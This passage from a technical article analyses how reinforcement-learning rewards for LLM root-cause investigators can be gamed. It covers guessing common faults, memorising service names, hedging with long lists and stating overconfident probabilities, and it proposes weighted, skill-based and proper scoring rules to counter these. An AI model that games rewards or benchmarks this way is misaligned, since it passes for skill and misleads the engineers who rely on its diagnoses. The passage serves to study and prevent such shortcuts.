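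GRPO compares answers to the same case. Payment is at fault in a third of cases and investigations fail 80% of the time, so guessing payment beats investigating in 1/3 × 0.8, or 27%, of comparisons. Investigating beats guessing when something else is at fault and the investigation succeeds, which happens in 2/3 × 0.2, or 13%, of comparisons. Training therefore reinforces the guess twice as often as the investigation. It favors investigating only when investigations succeed more than a third of the time, which is how often payment is at fault.

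By then the model may have almost stopped investigating. If it investigates in 1% of its answers, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an investigation. In the other groups, all eight answers name payment and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The model could keep guessing even though a better strategy exists.

A fixed guess is harder to beat under scores that accept lists. If five services are equally often at fault, a fixed list of all five has an Avg@5 of 0.6, so an investigation that names a single service must be right more than 60% of the time to score higher. Under AC@5, the fixed list always scores 1, so no investigation can beat it.

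These results are derived, and a real model would have more than two strategies to choose from. Related evidence comes from training without reinforcement learning. *LogRCA* (2024), which describes a system for finding the log lines that explain a failure, warns that unbalanced training data biases a model towards common causes and makes it miss rare ones.

Lee and colleagues showed how readily a small language model picks up a name. They asked Qwen3-4B to diagnose incidents in the bank system, and in some conditions added a worked example from another incident, meant to teach the model how to investigate.

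| Example in the prompt | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Same cause as the new incident | 56% |
| Same cause, component names hidden | 21% |
| Different cause | 9% |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers hid the names, so the model had mainly used the example to find out what to answer. When the example had a different cause, 44% of the answers still repeated it. This effect came from the prompt, not a reward, but a reward based only on the name would give a model no reason to prefer the procedure over the name.

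Lee and colleagues also examined FoundRoot-14B, a model trained for RCA with worked examples and reinforcement learning. In 72% of cases, its first answer was the component with the most anomalous metrics. The model's first answer was right in 83% of the incidents where that component was the cause and in none of the others. Unlike base-rate guessing, this shortcut uses evidence from the incident. The result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created the shortcut, but it does show that the training didn't remove it.

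### When the telemetry doesn't reveal the cause

Sometimes the telemetry looks the same whichever component is at fault. The posterior probabilities then equal the base rates, so even a perfect investigator scores best by guessing the most common cause.

Cases with no evidence of the root cause harm training because only guesses can earn a reward on them. An answer given after a careful search is no more likely to be right than an immediate guess, and it earns less if the developers penalize tool calls. A model also can't easily distinguish these cases from ones where the evidence is hard to find, so it may learn to stop searching early in both.

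*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) describes a check of 542 cases from existing benchmarks, including RCAEval. The researchers excluded 56, about 10%, because the data contained no evidence of the fault, and another 8 because the labels contradicted each other. For OpenRCA, Xu and colleagues had three engineers compare each record with the telemetry. They removed 77 of the 412 because data was missing, the label didn't match, or the telemetry didn't reveal the cause.

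Some of the remaining 335 may still be unrecoverable. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* gives three examples from the bank system. Traversal sells an incident-investigation product and argues that this kind of benchmark misses what its product does well, so it has an interest in finding flaws. Other researchers' findings about the same data help in judging the examples but don't settle any of them.

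In the first, the recorded fault is high memory use in the database Mysql02, starting at 14:57 on 4 March 2021. Traversal reports that memory use was about 98% before, during and after that time, so it doesn't show when the fault started. But Xu and colleagues explain that memory metrics didn't always show the bank's memory faults, and that their engineers confirmed some of them from response times and service logs. Flat memory use therefore doesn't prove that the case is unrecoverable. Somebody would have to check the response times and logs around 14:57, and even if these pointed to Mysql02, they might not show that memory was the reason.

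The second is a disk-space fault in a component called apache01. Traversal found anomalies in 13 components, many with more anomalies than apache01, and concluded that there is no principled way to choose apache01. This is too strong as a general claim about this dataset, because Lee and colleagues found that many of the bank's anomalies are routine. For example, one memory metric counts as anomalous in 97% of the periods without a fault.

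Ranking components by how rarely their signals look anomalous in normal operation put the true cause first in about two thirds of the bank's incidents. The ranking used the times of past incidents but not their causes, so it didn't depend on base rates. So a component with few anomalies can be identifiable if those anomalies are unusual, but this doesn't show that apache01's were.

The third example is the most convincing. The recorded fault is a high processor load in IG01, but Traversal reports that IG01 and IG02 behaved almost identically and that IG01's response time fell. Response times are weak evidence here anyway, because Lee and colleagues found that both components' response times count as slow in at least 97% of fault-free periods. If no other signal separates the two, an investigator can narrow the cause to the pair but must guess between them, and the best guess is the one that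 fails more often.

Three cases chosen by a vendor can't show how common the problem is among the bank's 136. Broader checks are more favourable to OpenRCA. Gopal and Krishnan audited 70 cases from the online market and found anomalous metrics on the labelled component in 69 of them. In 65, an anomaly occurred within a minute of the recorded start. Lee and colleagues found at least one anomalous signal on the true component in 99% of the bank's incidents.

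But an anomaly on the right component isn't enough to identify it when a dozen other components have anomalies too. Gopal and Krishnan's audit started from the recorded answer, and they point out that a model given the answer can build a case for it that the evidence alone wouldn't support. Xu and colleagues' engineers also knew the label when they checked each record. A stricter test would give engineers the telemetry without the label and count how often they identify the recorded cause.

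## Scoring rules that remove the advantage of common faults

An ordinary score gives the same credit for naming a common cause as for naming a rare one, so an investigator that guesses does best by naming the common one. A grader can remove this advantage by changing the credit for each answer or the mix of cases. The worked examples below are derived from the formulas, not measured.

### Subtracting a chance score

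Suppose that processor (CPU) faults cause 60% of a system's failures, so an investigator that always names CPU has an accuracy of 0.60. If the grader subtracted 0.60 from every score, that investigator would average zero, and one that is right 70% of the time would average 0.10. This makes results easier to read, as when Xu and colleagues subtracted chance from their OpenRCA results. But it lowers the score of every possible answer by the same amount, so the best answer stays the same. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds in reinforcement learning even if the amount subtracted differs from one question to the next.

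GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding the same constant to every reward does not affect training. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual division by the standard deviation also cancels any rescaling. Dividing the corrected score by its maximum, so that a perfect investigator gets 1, therefore does not affect training either.

Subtracting from the reward can have an effect if the amount depends on the answer. *GRPO-RM* (2025), which adapts GRPO to image models, subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for labelling a pixel as background, the most common class. The penalty applies only to that answer, so subtracting the group average doesn't cancel it.

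### Paying more for rare causes

Inverse-frequency weighting gives 1/(base rate) points for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. If CPU faults make up 60% of cases and expired certificates 5%, a correct answer scores 1.67 points for a CPU fault and 20 for an expired certificate.

To find the best answer under this rule, let b be a fault's base rate and L its likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing this evidence if that fault is the cause. Let E be the overall probability of the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is bL/E, so

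expected reward for naming the fault = (bL/E) × (1/b) = L/E

The base rate cancels, and E is the same for every answer. The best answer is therefore the fault under which the evidence is most likely. Here is an example with four types of fault, where E is 0.235:

| Fault | Base rate | Likelihood | Posterior | Expected weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Network | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
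| Configuration | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 2.13 |
| Certificate | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.28 |

An investigator that tries to be right as often as possible names CPU, while one that maximizes the weighted reward names configuration, even though that answer is right only 21% of the time. An investigator that always gives the same answer receives an average reward of 1 whichever fault it names, so always naming the most common fault no longer has an advantage. A perfect investigator receives an average of 4.

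With standard GRPO, however, the weights have no effect. All the answers in a group concern the same case, so they share the same weight. If the true cause is a certificate, a correct answer earns 20 instead of 1, but the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is also 20 times as large. Matrenok and colleagues derive this cancellation for any multiplier that all answers to a question share. A developer can avoid it by applying the weight to the advantage after the division, or by leaving out the division.

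Developers can also put the weights in the training loss instead of the reward. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) does this for a language model that labels what patients write. When a text has several labels, its weight depends on the rarest one. The same rule would be sensible for incidents with several causes. The researchers smooth the weights to keep the rarest labels from dominating.

Large weights make a score noisy. In a set of 100 cases with the base rates above, five involve a certificate, and they determine a quarter of the weighted score. Getting one more certificate case right raises the score by 5 percentage points, while getting one more CPU case right raises it by 0.4 points.

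A high reward for one answer can lead a model to give that answer even when it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether short Python programs were correct. Half the programs were correct, and the rest were copies with one change that broke them. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed amount, while "buggy" earned a reward only with an input that made the program fail. When an attempt to show a bug in a broken program was worth three times the fixed amount on average, two models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. Calling a correct program buggy could never earn a reward, because no input can expose a bug in it, but the models applied what they had learned from the broken programs to the correct ones too.

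When the attempt was worth only twice the fixed amount, the models judged correct programs about as well as before training. Rewarding certificate faults twelve times as much as CPU faults might also affect a model's judgement, and push it further towards rare faults than the formula predicts.

### When base rates are good evidence

The main objection to weighting is that base rates are evidence. If 60% of a company's failures are CPU faults, an engineer who sees the evidence in the table should check the CPU first. The weighted reward would train the investigator to recommend a different cause, which would be right less than half as often.

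The effect can be large enough to override strong evidence. Suppose the posterior is 0.90 for CPU, 0.08 for a certificate and 0.02 for the rest. The expected weighted reward is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, for CPU and 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, for the certificate. The investigator does best to name the certificate, though it is 90% sure that the CPU is at fault. The weights make finding a certificate fault worth twelve times as much as finding a CPU fault. A team might want to favor rarer faults to some extent, because engineers can usually find familiar ones without help, but it should choose the ratio deliberately instead of taking it from the case counts.

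However, the base rates in training may come from an injection plan or another company's failures, so they are often wrong for the system where the investigator will work. Suppose the real system has base rates of 0.30 for CPU, 0.20 for network, 0.40 for configuration and 0.10 for certificates. With the same likelihoods, the posterior for configuration is 0.61, and CPU falls to 0.18. An investigator that learned to go by likelihood would name the right fault, but one that learned the old base rates would not.

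Ideally, an investigator would learn what each fault looks like and add the local base rates afterwards. Image classification researchers have a standard way to do this. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) explains that dividing each posterior by the class's training frequency, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior for a world where all classes are equally common. In the example, that is 0.17 for CPU, 0.17 for network, 0.42 for configuration and 0.25 for certificates. Multiplying these values by the fault frequencies of the real system and rescaling again gives the right posterior for that system. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes the first step in logarithms, where the division becomes a subtraction. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026)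 makes the adjustment while the system is in use.

The method works only if the model's probabilities are already accurate and each fault produces the same evidence in deployment as in training. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) criticises the second assumption because a few examples of a rare class may not represent it well. The assumption is also a problem for injected faults, because a tool that overloads a processor at a constant rate may leave a cleaner trace than a real bug.

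An investigator that submits only a name can't use this method, because an answer of "configuration" doesn't show whether CPU was a close second. If the training frequencies match those of the real system and all faults matter equally, the unweighted score is the better reward.

### Macro-averages and skill scores

Macro-averaged accuracy is the evaluation counterpart of inverse-frequency weighting. The grader calculates accuracy separately for each fault type and averages the results with equal weight. This score equals the average weighted reward divided by the number of fault types, so always naming CPU scores 0.25 in the four-fault example.

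Macro-averaging matters less for methods that never learn from recorded causes. Hu and colleagues gave fault types equal weight in three benchmarks. Nothing changed in RCAEval, only a few close comparisons changed in OpenRCA, and 1 of 40 comparisons between published methods changed in PetShop. These methods could do little to exploit fault frequencies, so their results are weak evidence of how macro-averaging would affect models trained on a score.

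Weather forecasters have worried about the same problem since the 1880s, because someone who never predicts a tornado is nearly always right. In 1992, Gandin and Murphy proposed that a score should be equitable, meaning that it gives the same expected value to everyone who ignores the evidence, whether they answer at random or always give the same answer. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) explains that a score without this property can rank a random forecaster above one with some skill, in which case the skilled forecaster could score higher by guessing.

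Gandin and Murphy also required the score to be a weighted sum of the counts of right and wrong forecasts, with weights that depend only on the base rate. For yes-or-no forecasts, the Peirce skill score is essentially the only one that meets both requirements. It is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, minus the share of non-events for which the forecaster predicted an event. Hogan and colleagues argue that evaluators can drop the weighted-sum requirement, but it is useful in a training reward because it lets the grader score each case separately.

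*Multicategorical Skill Scores*, a forecast evaluation guide from the Developmental Testbed Center, gives the Hanssen-Kuipers discriminant as the form of the Peirce score for more than two possible answers. Apart from a constant divisor, the reward for each case is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the base rate of the fault the investigator named. The expected reward is that fault's posterior probability minus its base rate, so an investigator who always names the same fault averages zero.

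In the four-fault example, the expected reward is −0.09 for naming CPU and 0.11 for naming configuration, so configuration is again the best answer. But this rule is less extreme than inverse-frequency weighting. The investigator that is 90% sure of CPU has an expected reward of 0.30 for naming CPU and 0.03 for naming the certificate. This rule is probably the better choice for developers who want a reward that gives no advantage to a constant guess but still favors an answer backed by strong evidence.

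GRPO's division by the standard deviation interferes with this rule too. Suppose an investigator has no evidence, and each group contains only the answers "CPU" and "certificate". CPU gets the higher reward in the 60% of cases where it is the cause, and certificate gets it in the other 40%. The division removes the size of these differences, so training still favours CPU. Without the division, training would favour neither answer, because both have the same expected reward.

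Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people who label the same items, uses a similar correction:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here chance is the accuracy the investigator would have if someone shuffled its answers among the cases. Weather forecasters call the same formula the Heidke skill score. The table compares an investigator that always names CPU with one that identifies each type of fault half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three types.

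| Investigator | Accuracy | Macro-averaged accuracy | Kappa | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names CPU | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time on every type | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Plain accuracy ranks the constant guess first, and the other three measures reverse the order. Kappa is harder to use as a reward because its chance term depends on how often the investigator gives each answer across all cases.

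Skill scores also have weaknesses. Livezey, of the US National Weather Service, warned that forecasters could manipulate the service's modified Heidke score in several ways, and recommended the Gerrity score. That score is for categories with a natural order, such as light, moderate and heavy rain, but fault types have no natural order. Hogan and colleagues caution that an equitable score only stops random forecasters from gaining by hedging, so a forecaster with some skill might still gain.

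Some scores are equitable only with a very large number of cases. Hogan and colleagues found that, for an event that occurs in 2% of 1,000 cases, random forecasts received about −0.5 instead of zero on two such scores. RCA benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 cases.

### Balanced cases and held-out services

Researchers can inject every fault equally often instead of weighting the answers. The posterior then depends only on the likelihoods, so ordinary accuracy has the same best answer as the weighted reward. Balancing also works with standard GRPO, because it changes the number of groups for each fault but not the rewards within a group.

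An experiment outside RCA shows the effect that balance can have. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train a small language model on three classification tasks. One task was to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital, which 22% of patients did. They measured macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores.

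| Hospital task | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.620 |
| After training on unbalanced batches | 0.586 |
| After training on balanced batches | 0.652 |

The model trained on unbalanced batches predicted a return in only 6% of cases. By this measure, reinforcement learning had made it worse.

Balancing made almost no difference in the other two tasks, even though the rarest class in one of them made up only 11% of cases. The model was already much better at those tasks before reinforcement learning, with a macro-F1 of about 0.82 on each. This fits the earlier derivation, in which training favours the common answer only while investigating succeeds less often than guessing. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and three tasks are too few to confirm it.

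A benchmark can be balanced at one level and uneven at another. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in eight categories. The largest category, scheduling, has 164 cases and the smallest, infrastructure, has 40, mostly because scheduling includes 12 types of fault and infrastructure only four. The average number of cases per type varies less between categories, from about 10 to 19. An investigator that always guessed "scheduling" would get the category right 22% of the time, but this wouldn't help it much, because *Cloud-OpsBench* requires both the exact component and the exact type.

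Filtering can also undo a balanced plan. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because the faults produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms, and Fang and colleagues discarded most of theirs. If some fault types are filtered out more often than others, the remaining cases will be uneven despite the plan. Researchers should count the cases of each type again after filtering.

A balanced dataset also doesn't stop a model from learning which services can fail. RCAEval is balanced, but a fixed list of its five faulty services still has an Avg@5 of 0.6. Testing on services that were never at fault in training can detect this, because a memorised list of names then scores zero.

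*Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) reports a test of this kind. For each fault type, the researchers used 60% of the faulty components for training and the other 40% for testing. The scores of two earlier methods, DiagFusion and TVDiag, fell sharply on every dataset. The researchers attribute this to how these methods represent alerts, which doesn't generalize to alerts missing from the training data. Their own method's scores also fell, more for identifying the fault type than for finding the component.

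This split may be less strict than it looks. If the researchers drew the 60% separately for each fault type, a service held out for CPU faults could still appear in training as the cause of network faults. With five fault types per service, only about 1% of services (0.4 to the fifth power) would be absent from all the training cases. A stricter test would hold out a service for every fault type. A separate test could hold out whole fault types to show whether the investigator can locate faults of a type absent from training.

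A model may score lower on held-out services because they are harder to diagnose, so a lower score doesn't prove that it memorised names. Hu and colleagues found that results can change between systems even when the methods have learned no names. They ranked published methods on all but one system in a benchmark, then compared methods with adjacent ranks on the system they had left out. The lower-ranked method was more accurate in 8 of 36 comparisons. Running an untrained method on the same held-out cases would show how much of a drop comes from the cases themselves.

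Held-out cases also don't remove the incentive, because training still rewards the familiar names. Developers could remove it by giving the services new random names in each training case. The model would lose some real information, since a name like "payment" indicates what a service does. It might also still recognise a service by its place in the call graph.

### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two cases have similar symptoms but different causes. For example, a slow payment service might delay checkout in one case and a slow shipping service in the other, and only the traces show which is responsible. The grader gives credit only if the investigator identifies the correct cause in both cases.

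An investigator that always names payment then earns nothing, however common payment faults are in the rest of the data, because it is always wrong about the second case. Guessing at random between the two names succeeds in at most a quarter of pairs. If the telemetry doesn't distinguish the two cases, no investigator can do better than that, so such a pair isn't useful.

In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's examples, the twin programs differ by a single number, and one call to the function reveals the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov scored each program separately, so their experiment doesn't test scoring by pairs. Matching services this closely would be harder, because researchers would have to keep the traffic the same and change only the location of the fault.

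Pairing cases does not prevent hedging with lists. If the grader only checks whether the cause is on the list, an investigator can submit "payment, shipping" in both cases and always pass. Submitting RCAEval's five names every time would pass every pair drawn from those services. The grader therefore has to accept only one name or penalize extra ones. For instance, it could score each case by recall-gated precision and multiply the two scores. The constant two-name list would then score 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as the best random guess.

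Rewarding cases in pairs also makes success rarer, so early in training many groups would contain no successes. Recall-gated precision has the same problem when an incident has two causes. Pairing can also mean that a correct answer receives no reward because the answer to the other case was wrong. A developer might therefore train on balanced single cases first and introduce pairs later, or use pairs only for testing.

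### Designing the two corrections together

A penalty for long lists can make base-rate guessing more attractive. In the four-fault example, an investigator with no evidence has a posterior equal to the base rates. The table shows its expected score under three rules, with and without inverse-frequency weights. The weighted scores are divided by four so that a perfect investigator scores 1 in every column.

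| List submitted | Cause anywhere on the list | F1 | Recall-gated precision | Cause anywhere, weighted | F1, weighted | Recall-gated precision, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CPU, network | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Without any correction, the investigator does best by listing every possible fault. F1 and recall-gated precision prevent this by penalizing longer lists, but the best answer is then a base-rate guess that names only CPU, the most common fault.

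Weighting alone doesn't discourage long lists, since listing all four faults still earns a perfect score. Under F1, weighting even makes the full list the best answer again, because it makes the four faults equally valuable guesses and F1 favours listing everything when all the candidates are equally good. Only weighted recall-gated precision gives every list the same score, so an investigator without evidence gains nothing from either kind of hedging. An investigator with some evidence does best by naming the single fault with the highest likelihood.

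A grader that adds weights also needs to change the fixed penalty per name. In the four-fault example, with the earlier penalty of 0.10 and an unweighted score, CPU, network and configuration are worth listing. If the grader weights the credit for finding the cause but not the penalty, each name adds its expected weighted reward minus the penalty. All four faults are then worth listing, because the lowest expected reward is 0.85.

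With these weights and a penalty of 1 per name, the investigator should list exactly those faults that the evidence has made more likely than their base rates. In the example, these are configuration and certificate. The list leaves out CPU, which is still the most probable cause, so an engineer reading it would have to know that it shows the faults whose probability has risen, not the most probable faults.

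Balancing the cases so that all four faults are equally common changes the best list in a similar way. The posteriors then range from 0.17 to 0.42, so all four faults are again worth listing at a penalty of 0.10. A developer who balances a dataset but keeps the old penalty could see longer lists even though the evidence has not changed.

GRPO makes the penalty per name harder to set. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the intended strength of a penalty on long responses. If every list in a group contains the true cause, the rewards differ only by the penalty, so the shortest list gets the same advantage whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1 per name. If some lists miss the cause, the cause's weight also matters. A penalty of 0.10 per name is trivial next to a reward of 20 for a certificate, but less so next to 1.67 for CPU. Leaving out the division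 keeps the penalty per name the same in every group.

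## Scoring stated probabilities instead of lists

The rules so far score only names, so an investigator can express doubt only through the length and order of its list. A grader can instead ask for a probability with each name and score the probabilities. In the twelve-service example, the best answer is then the posterior, with 0.45 for A, 0.20 for B and so on. The results here and in the worked examples below come from the formulas, not experiments.

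The investigator can name only A to E of the twelve services and give the remaining 0.10 to "none of these". But if the grader gave full credit for "none of these" whenever the cause was missing from the list, an investigator could get full credit every time by naming nothing and putting a probability of 1 on that option. A safer grader divides the 0.10 evenly among the seven unnamed services. Each gets about 0.014, the same as in the full posterior, and an investigator that names nothing gets the score of an even forecast over all twelve.

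"None of these" can also cover a cause outside the known components, such as a third-party service. If the cause is a known component in every training case, the model scores best by giving this option zero probability, and it may keep doing so in production. Developers can counter this by leaving the true component off the candidate list in some training cases.

### The logarithmic and Brier scores

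A proper scoring rule has its highest expected value when the forecaster states its real probabilities. Suppose the investigator believes that cause i has probability pᵢ but states qᵢ, and the stated probabilities add up to 1. The two best-known rules are

logarithmic score = log₂(q of the true cause)

Brier loss = Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

where oᵢ is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. The logarithmic score is 0 at best and has no lower limit. The Brier loss runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty about a wrong cause. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses the logarithmic score for forecasts over many possible answers.

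Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes the probabilities are p gets the best expected score only by stating p. In natural logarithms, the expected score for stating q minus that for stating p is Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). Since ln x is never more than x − 1, this sum is at most Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1), which equals Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ, or zero. The two expected scores are equal only if q equals p.

For the Brier loss, the expected value of each term is

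(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The investigator can't change the second part by choosing qᵢ, and the first part is smallest when qᵢ equals pᵢ.

The table shows the expected improvement over an even forecast for five possible answers in the twelve-service example.

| Stated probabilities | Logarithmic gain (bits) | Reduction in Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior | 1.11 | 0.184 |
| 1/12 for every service | 0 | 0 |
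| 0.20 for each of A to E | −∞ | 0.077 |
| 0.90 for A, the rest shared evenly | −0.21 | −0.074 |
| 1 for A | −∞ | −0.183 |

A flat spread over all twelve services gains nothing, so listing every service earns no credit. Under the log score, a flat spread over A to E gains 1.26 bits in the 90% of cases where the cause is one of the five, but the loss is infinite in the other 10%. The Brier score is much more lenient and still rates that forecast better than a flat spread over all twelve. It also barely penalizes leaving out "none of these". If the investigator scales up the probabilities of A to E to add up to 1, the reduction in Brier loss falls only from 0.184 to 0.179.

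### What the evidence added

An investigator can also beat the even forecast by knowing which faults are common. In the four-fault example, where 60% of failures are CPU faults, stating the four base rates every time gains 0.51 bits per case without reading any telemetry. A better comparison is with the base-rate forecast:

gain = log₂(q of the true cause / base rate of the true cause)

A base-rate forecast gains zero in every case, so the average gain measures how much the evidence added. The evidence in that example has an expected gain of 0.09 bits. Proof of a certificate fault, whose base rate is 0.05, would gain 4.3 bits.

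Subtracting the base-rate score doesn't affect training, just as subtracting the chance score didn't. An investigator without evidence should still state the base rates, unlike under frequency weighting, but an engineer can see that it states "CPU, 0.60" every time. Because the answer includes probabilities, a team can also replace the training base rates with those of its own system.

Calibration alone doesn't reveal base-rate guessing. An investigator is calibrated if, for example, the causes it gives a probability of 0.6 are correct 60% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. An investigator that always answers "CPU, 0.60" has an ECE of zero if CPU faults make up 60% of cases. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a study of reward models, compares methods by Brier and logarithmic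 scores, though it also reports ECE.

### Multiple-choice tests and partial knowledge

These rules have a long history in education, because an ordinary multiple-choice mark doesn't distinguish a student who knows the answer from one who guessed it. Between 1961 and 1965, de Finetti in Italy, van Naerssen in the Netherlands, Toda in Japan and Roby in the United States independently found scores that students could maximize only by stating their real confidence in each option. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) derives the condition that such a score must meet for a question with two possible answers, and gives a method for generating an almost unlimited number of these scores. *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics* (Shuford and Massengill, 1966) works out students' best strategies under six ways of marking a test, and finds that only marking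 stated probabilities satisfactorily separates guessing from higher degrees of knowledge.

Asking for less than a full set of probabilities can also work. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) describes a method in which workers tick every option they believe could be correct, which shows some of their partial knowledge. This may reveal little in RCA, since an honest investigator in the twelve-service example would have to tick all twelve.

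*Eliciting Truthful Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) studies a respondent who chooses one of several answers about an uncertain event and is paid according to that answer and what happens. If each answer stands for a set of probabilities, payments can make the truthful answer the best choice only if each set is an unbroken range. A question with the options "A is at fault with probability below 0.5" and "0.5 or more" would qualify, but one with an option for "either very likely or very unlikely" would not.

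### Declining to answer

A grader can build such a two-range question into the score by letting the investigator either name a cause or decline. Declining (abstention) differs from "none of these", which is a claim about the cause and can be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating t in the question. For a cause with probability p, the expected score is

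p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the investigator in the twelve-service example should decline, because A has a probability of only 0.45. With t at 0.25, it should name A. For a single name, this is the fixed cost per candidate again, on a different scale.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, declining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language-model benchmarks gave no credit for declining. A 2026 follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a check in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, the check lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score under a one-point penalty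 for wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always declining.

That experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but didn't train the models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that when a model was trained with GRPO on randomly chosen values of t, the size of the penalty gave it little direct signal about which threshold applied. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As with the fixed deduction per candidate, the division removes the size of the penalty, so training favours naming A over declining if A is right more than half the time, whatever t is. The researchers instead varied t on a schedule, and trained one model to behave differently at different thresholds.

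### Training on correctness and confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state one answer and its confidence q in that answer. Their reward, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The first term is necessary because a model trained on the second alone could deliberately give a wrong answer with zero confidence and lose nothing. If the model is honest about an answer with probability p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Naming A in the twelve-service example earns 0.20 and naming B earns 0.04, so the most probable cause is still the best answer.

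Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, which has no limit on its losses. With natural logarithms, naming A at 0.45 would have an expected reward of 0.45 − 0.69, or −0.24. Naming a service that is certainly healthy, with a confidence of 0, would earn 0, which is better. This problem doesn't arise when the investigator gives probabilities for all the candidates, because it can't choose which one the grader scores.

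In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
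|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration term greatly reduced overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Just prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34. Calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar datasets, which is a concern for an investigator that moves from a test system to a real one. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when it answered the same question several times.

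Asking for all the probabilities at once may help with such contradictions. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models list every plausible answer plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. Any other total received a reward of −1. They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with versions that stated one answer or two. On open-ended questions, including difficult medical cases, all three were 33% to 34% accurate. ECE was 0.25 with one answer, 0.15 with two and 0.09 with the full set. In a separate test without training, removing "None of the above" raised the model's ECE from 0.33 to 0.50.

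*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to three answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset where the model suggested diagnoses from symptoms, adding the calibration term reduced the ECE for the whole set of answers from 0.13 to 0.02. The model found more of the plausible diagnoses than one trained to give a single answer, but its first answer was right less often (43% compared with 55%).

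The method worked less well on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, but the model gave them confidences that still added up to about 1, and training didn't correct this. The results of Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a "none of these" option might have. Puri and colleagues' reward still includes a point if any of the three answers is right, so the model has a reason to fill every place, though readers can at least use the stated probabilities to spot the filler.

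GRPO's division can also undo the effect of a proper score. Suppose every answer in a group names A, which is the cause in 60% of such cases, and some answers state a confidence of 0.6 while others state 1. Under RLCR, the expected reward is 0.36 for answers that state 0.6 and 0.20 for those that state 1. But the overconfident answers earn more in the 60% of cases where A is the cause, so training with the division favours them. A proof in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) implies that other smooth proper scores have the same weakness, because higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer under any of them. Wang, Ma and Liu leave out the division, following Damani and colleagues.

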